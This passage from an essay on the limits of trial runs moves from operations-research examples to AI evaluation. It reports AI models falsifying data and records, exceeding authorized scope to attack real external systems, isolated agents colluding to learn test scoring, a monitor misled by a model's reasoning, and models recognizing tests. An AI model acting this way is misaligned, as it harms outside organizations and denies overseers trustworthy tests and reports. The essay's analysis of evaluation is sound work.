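A manager who can't check every price can still try the pricing system in a few shops first. A trial run can reveal a constraint that nobody thought to include. Dantzig learned that his diet model needed a limit on salt only when he tasted the bouillon it recommended.

Dantzig could learn something about eating 200 bouillon cubes a day from one cup of broth because three assumptions held. The trial resembled the later use, since he tasted the same cubes that his menu prescribed. The harm was small, and he could end it by spitting out the broth. And the cubes tasted the same whether or not he was testing them. These assumptions can be called resemblance, containment and constancy. They obviously hold for bouillon, but each of them can fail for an AI system.

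### A simulated trial at Eastman Chemical

Operations researchers often run their trials in simulation. *Simulation as an implementation/support platform for O.R.* (Cope and Lakshmanan, 2012) describes how Eastman Chemical did this. After analysts had verified and validated an optimization model, they fed its solution into a separate simulation that included uncertainty, risks and practical rules. They then showed the results to the people who would use the plan. When the users objected, the analysts added constraints to the optimization model or changed its logic. They repeated this process, and the company carried out the plan only once the whole team was confident.

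Cope and Lakshmanan don't list the added constraints or report how the plans later performed. But the users found things to change in a model that had already passed its other checks.

Testing a plan in simulation is safe because it doesn't affect the plant, and an optimization model has no information about whether its plan will be simulated or carried out. But the simulation may not match the plant, since analysts who forget a limit when they write the optimization model can easily forget it again when they write the simulation. Eastman's analysts also revised the simulation when users objected to it, which helps but adds work. Cope and Lakshmanan recommend the method mainly for large, complex models and for models that clients will run regularly themselves.

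### Three hundred clean trials

Suppose a system gets through n trials without a failure. Let p be the true chance that any one output is faulty, and assume that the trials are independent. The chance of a clean record is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5 percent, since any higher failure rate would produce a clean record less than one time in 20:

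(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. After 300 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1 percent.

How long it takes to collect 300 trials depends on the task. A hospital ward produces 13 four-week rosters a year, while a large data center might place three virtual machines a second.

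| Clean trials | Failure rate still possible | Time for one ward's rosters | Time for the data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 21% | 1 year | 4 seconds |
| 300 | 1% | 23 years | Under 2 minutes |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 230 years | 17 minutes |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 230,000 years | 12 days |

A small number of trials can miss rare behaviour in an AI model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the evaluation group Apollo Research gave Astra a simulated research task, and the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17 percent. If Apollo had stopped after 300 runs, it would have had a 60 percent chance of seeing no falsification. In another 20,000 runs, the instructions explained what harm inaccurate data would do, and Astra falsified nothing, which puts the upper bound on the falsification rate under those conditions at 0.015 percent.

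The bound covers only failures that somebody notices. If a head nurse notices one faulty roster in five, 300 rosters without a complaint are compatible with a failure rate of 5 percent.

The bound also covers only the mix of conditions in the trial. Suppose hurricanes threaten the pharmacy on one day in 1,000, and its pricing service overcharges for water on all of those days and no others. A 300-day trial has a 74 percent chance of including no such day, in which case the owner would learn nothing about how the service behaves in a storm. The service's overall failure rate is 0.1 percent, well below the bound, but every failure comes when customers most need water.

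### Staged release

Software companies often treat the first days of real use as a trial. In a staged release, a company gives a new version to a small share of its users, watches for problems, and then either extends the release or withdraws it.

Suppose people use a program a million times a day and one use in 10,000 goes wrong. If the company releases it to everyone, about 100 uses go wrong a day. If the company starts with 1 percent of users, it can expect about one failure a day and has a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one within three days. Over those three days, the trial would cause about three failures, compared with about 300 in a full release.

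Google used production pilots in this way for the scheduling method that relies on predicted lifetimes of virtual machines, before extending it to all its data centers. Worah and Maas report that the method has been in production since early 2024. They are rightly more careful about two newer methods that Google had tried only in simulation, writing that the simulations "suggest" one of them would increase the share of empty servers by about another 0.4 percentage points.

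AI companies also release models in stages, though not always as a trial. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) says the company began with a small group of trusted partners because the US government asked it to, and planned general release in the following weeks. For the next flagship, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced access for a limited set of organizations first, then for all paying ChatGPT users "over the coming days".

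A trial of a few days can find a fault that crashes a program, but it is far too short to show that a roster wears nurses down over six months, or that advice which pleased customers in September cost them money by spring. Trusted partners may also use a model differently from the public, so even a long first stage might miss what happens once the public uses it.

### When the work changes

A company that buys a general-purpose model will give it tasks and instructions that its developer never tried, and small differences from the developer's trials can change the model's behaviour a great deal.

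After its agents attacked the Hugging Face platform during a test in July 2026, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. But when the UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra in its own simulated cybersecurity exercises, Astra went outside the intended scope in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 percent. In those runs, the institute hadn't specified whether the internet was off limits. When it ruled out internet access more explicitly, the figure fell to 2 in 500.

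The tests were different, so these results don't contradict each other. But a customer who had seen only OpenAI's result might have expected Astra never to exceed its scope. In the institute's tests, a change in the instructions altered the rate about thirtyfold, and customers write their own instructions, often leaving out what seems obvious to them.

The model also changes. OpenAI published system cards for GPT-5.6 on June 26, 2026, for GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and for GPT-6.2 on November 17 (*GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026). A ward gets through about five rosters in that time. If its roster service always moves to the newest one, the hospital gets only two or three rosters from each model. Older results are still of some use because successive models have a lot in common, but they no longer count towards n in the 3/n bound.

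Developers can make trial runs more like actual use by replaying real work. OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 tasks from its internal use of Codex, its coding agent, and Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. That is good evidence about programming at OpenAI, but a hospital would need to replay work from its own past months, including months when things went badly.

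### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026, some trials of AI models harmed outsiders, although trials are supposed to limit harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four incidents in which Claude models gained access to other organizations' systems during security tests built by an outside partner. The models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the real internet. The incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

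Anthropic found three of the incidents in July. The fourth had happened in January and stayed undetected until August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity.

At first Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had also behaved badly, by explaining away evidence that the systems were real and by pursuing their tasks recklessly. It found no sign that the models had tried to hide their actions or had goals beyond the assigned exercises. It believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, and that similar behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to attack anything.

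Anthropic's usual tests before release had given no warning of misbehavior this severe. They had never included a security exercise that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and had no permitted solution. Anthropic later built three simulations based on the year's incidents, and the results for Claude Mythos 5 varied so much that running only one simulation could have been falsely reassuring. The model took severely harmful actions in 82 percent of runs in one simulation, tried to leave its test environment in 59 percent of runs in another, and never carried out the attack in the third.

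Anthropic might have taken one earlier result as a faint warning. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra exercises meant to teach it to respect boundaries. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic released it and is now reasonably confident that leaving out the exercises was a mistake. As with the 17 falsifications in 10,000 runs, a small difference is easy to miss or discount when tests are noisy.

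The Hugging Face incident was much larger. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored. The transcripts were so long that METR had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

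The 3/n bound also assumes independent runs, but if agents can exchange ideas, one agent's bad idea can quickly spread to hundreds of others. A thousand isolated runs without incident would therefore be weak evidence of how the same agents behave once they can communicate. METR also found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, so people can't always trust the record of a trial.

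Software that monitors a trial can also be misled. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, apparently because the model had kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. The monitor flagged about 50 percent after Anthropic removed the model's reasoning from the transcript.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concluded that AI labs can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments. Two companies have since tightened isolation and added monitoring that can stop a run. Developers have to put these measures in place before a trial starts, without knowing how much the system needs them.

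All of these incidents involved capable agents that had tools, many hours to work and instructions to break into something. A roster service that can only return a roster could hardly do comparable damage in a trial. Careful design can also keep more ordinary faults from spreading. Google built its lifetime predictor into the scheduler partly because separate prediction servers would themselves have depended on the scheduler, so a failure in one could have spread to the other.

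### Systems that recognize a test

Given the same data, a linear program finds the same best score whether the run is a trial or a factory will act on the plan.

General-purpose AI models can often tell, or at least suspect, that they are being tested. In October 2025, *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognized when it was being tested. By September 2026, Apollo found that GPT-6 Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1 percent of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7 percent for the older GPT-5.5. At its maximum setting, Astra did so in 50.6 percent of samples. Apollo had only three days to test Astra, and it concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. OpenAI's November system card reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation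 awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to highlights quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

A model that recognizes a test may not change its behaviour, but in the worst case it always behaves well when it suspects one. Only the runs without suspicion then count as trials. If 41.1 percent of 300 clean runs show suspicion, 177 useful runs remain, and the upper bound on the failure rate in real use rises from 1 percent to 1.7 percent. If 95 percent show suspicion, only 15 remain, and the upper bound rises to 18 percent.

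That correction would be manageable if models always wrote it down when they detected a possible test. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Schoen and Nitishinskaya, gives reason to doubt that they do. It follows an older model, o3, through a stage of training that was meant to improve its abilities and included no alignment training. During this stage, the share of alignment tests in which o3 wrote that it was in one rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya think reasoning about how a task will be graded may simply help a model get high scores.

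In one of their tests, which checks whether a model will falsify records under pressure, the share of samples with reasoning about grading or oversight then fell from 54.9 percent to 2.7 percent by the time OpenAI released o3, and misbehavior fell from 95.2 percent to 0.7 percent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or to stop writing about the grader.

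Soares expected a dangerous system to behave well until testing ended, but a system can also behave worse when it believes it is being tested. In Anthropic's simulation based on the Mythos 5 incident, whenever a model took a severely harmful action, it had expressed a belief that at least part of the situation was fake. That belief was correct, so the simulation may overstate how often such models would do harm in reality. During the actual incident, however, Mythos 5 repeatedly described real systems as simulated. Anthropic doubts that this stated belief explains much of the behavior, because making the situation look more real hardly changed the model's actions until the evidence was unambiguous.

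It is therefore hard to tell even in which direction a test result is wrong. UK AISI had the same difficulty with Astra, which often considered whether its surroundings were simulated and sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies in them.

### Which services escape the problem

Defenders of bounded AI services can reasonably argue that trial runs are a good guide to how some systems will behave in use. A narrow task that comes up thousands of times a day provides plenty of relevant trials, and a fixed scheduling rule cannot detect that it is being tested. Engineers can read the code of the rule that AlphaEvolve found for Borg, for example, and confirm that nothing in it depends on whether anyone is watching. They can check an ordinary linear program in the same way, including one that a language model wrote.

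A narrow learned model probably doesn't act differently when tested either, even if people can't read it. Recognizing a test would presumably not have made Google's lifetime predictor more accurate in training, so its developers don't need to wonder whether it behaves differently in trials. They still have to worry about whether trials resemble actual use, because customers may start using virtual machines in new ways.

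A general model sold for a narrow task, such as the one behind a roster service built on GPT-6.2 Astra, can still recognize a test. Fixing the model's weights doesn't prevent this, because its input can contain clues, such as invented names or a temptation that seems too convenient. Giving it ordinary work doesn't eliminate reasoning about grading and oversight either, since Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that such reasoning increased on hard engineering tasks as well as on alignment tests. It was rare in actual use, though they counted only what the models wrote down. They confirmed it in about 0.01 percent of a sample of OpenAI's internal Codex conversations and about 0.03 percent of responses in a sample of ChatGPT traffic.

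A hospital buying a roster service can remove most of the clues that the service is being tested by running it in parallel with the current method. Every month, the hospital sends the service its real staffing requests but keeps using the head nurse's rosters. If the service receives exactly what it would receive in real use, it has no way to infer that it is being tested. This works because a roster is a single finished proposal. An agent that messages nurses and acts on their replies would need simulated replies, which could reveal the test.

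A parallel run also lacks the main benefit of a trial, because nobody works the proposed shifts. If a night has no senior nurse, no emergency will expose the omission, so the head nurse has to notice it by reading the roster. To learn how the roster affects patients and staff, the hospital has to use it somewhere, perhaps on one ward with an experienced nurse on call. It would then have 13 rosters a year as evidence.
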